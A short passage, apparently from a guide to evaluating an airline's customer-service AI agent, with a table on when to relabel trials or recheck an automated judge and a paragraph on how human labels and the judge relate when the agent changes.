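| **The airline's policy or the definition of success** | Relabel the old trials that the change affects, and update the judge |
| **The mix of customers' requests** | Label a new random sample of live conversations |
| **Nothing that the team knows of** | Compare the judge with each month's random labels, in case a supplier has changed a model |

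Fiedler distinguishes between the first two rows. A human label records whether a particular trial was good, so it stays valid when a different judge reads that trial, but it can't show how the judge will treat a different agent's work. If a small change to the agent passes the automatic tests, the team can release it without waiting for 200 new labels. The weekly samples can then build up, as long as the team doesn't combine the new version's trials with the old version's labels.
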